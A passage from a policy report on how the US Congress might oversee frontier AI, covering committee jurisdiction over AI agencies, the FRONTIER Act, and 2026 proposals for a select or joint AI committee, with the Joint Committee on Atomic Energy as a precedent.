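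The plans that give someone the power to block a model mostly rely on people outside government to judge the model. Commerce would therefore need enough experts of its own to tell whether an evaluator was wrong. The FRONTIER Act pays for its registry with company fees but provides no other money for the under secretary's office. Congress might have to combine the act with something like the budget IFP proposed to make it work.

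### Which committees would be responsible?

Committees in Congress divide responsibility for AI much as the agencies do. The table lists the main committees for some of the powers and offices involved.

| Subject | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| NIST and CAISI | Commerce | Science |
| Export controls | Banking | Foreign Affairs |
| Defense Production Act | Banking | Financial Services |
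| NSA | Armed Services; Intelligence | Armed Services; Intelligence |
| CISA | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security |
| Research at Energy's laboratories | Energy and Natural Resources | Science |

The June export controls involved several of these committees. Senators who wanted to know why the Commerce Department had ignored CAISI's tests might have called Lutnick before the Commerce Committee, but the Banking Committee handles export-control law. The FRONTIER Act would send emergency orders to four committees: Senate Commerce, House Energy and Commerce, and the two Judiciary committees. The House Science Committee, which has followed CAISI closely, would not receive them.

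The Senate Commerce Committee has a great deal of influence because both Warner's July bill and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill went there. Cruz, its chair, canceled a session on AI legislation before the August recess to focus on child safety, according to Stan. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is likely to take over as chair in January. In October she published six principles for AI law in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). They include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

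Other senators want a new committee. Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, called in September for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). After the midterm elections, Senator John Hickenlooper raised the idea in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to become majority leader (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted the committee to complement the existing ones and have enough power and resources to keep up with the technology. He also suggested considering a ban on "Recursive Self-Improvement," which would be much stricter than Amodei's waiting period.

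Van Hollen replied with a different plan, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026). The House and Senate would form a bipartisan joint committee, and existing committees would keep overseeing the AI industry. He would also bring bipartisan AI bills to the Senate, including measures for mandatory independent evaluations and developer liability. Senate Democrats were still debating how to act quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press article *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

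A new committee's influence would depend on its powers. The Senate Intelligence Committee, created as a select committee in 1976, can write bills and question nominees. It also reserves seats for members of other committees with an interest in intelligence, which makes those committees more willing to accept it. A committee that could only hold hearings would attract less opposition but might do little more than give agencies another panel to brief. Hickenlooper told his colleagues that the new committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI, which could make Republicans reluctant to join.

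Congress has tried a powerful joint committee before. The 1946 law that created the Atomic Energy Commission also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which could write nuclear legislation for both chambers. For three decades, the commission and its successors answered mainly to this one committee. But many critics thought it had become too supportive of nuclear power. In 1977, Congress abolished it and divided its work among other committees.
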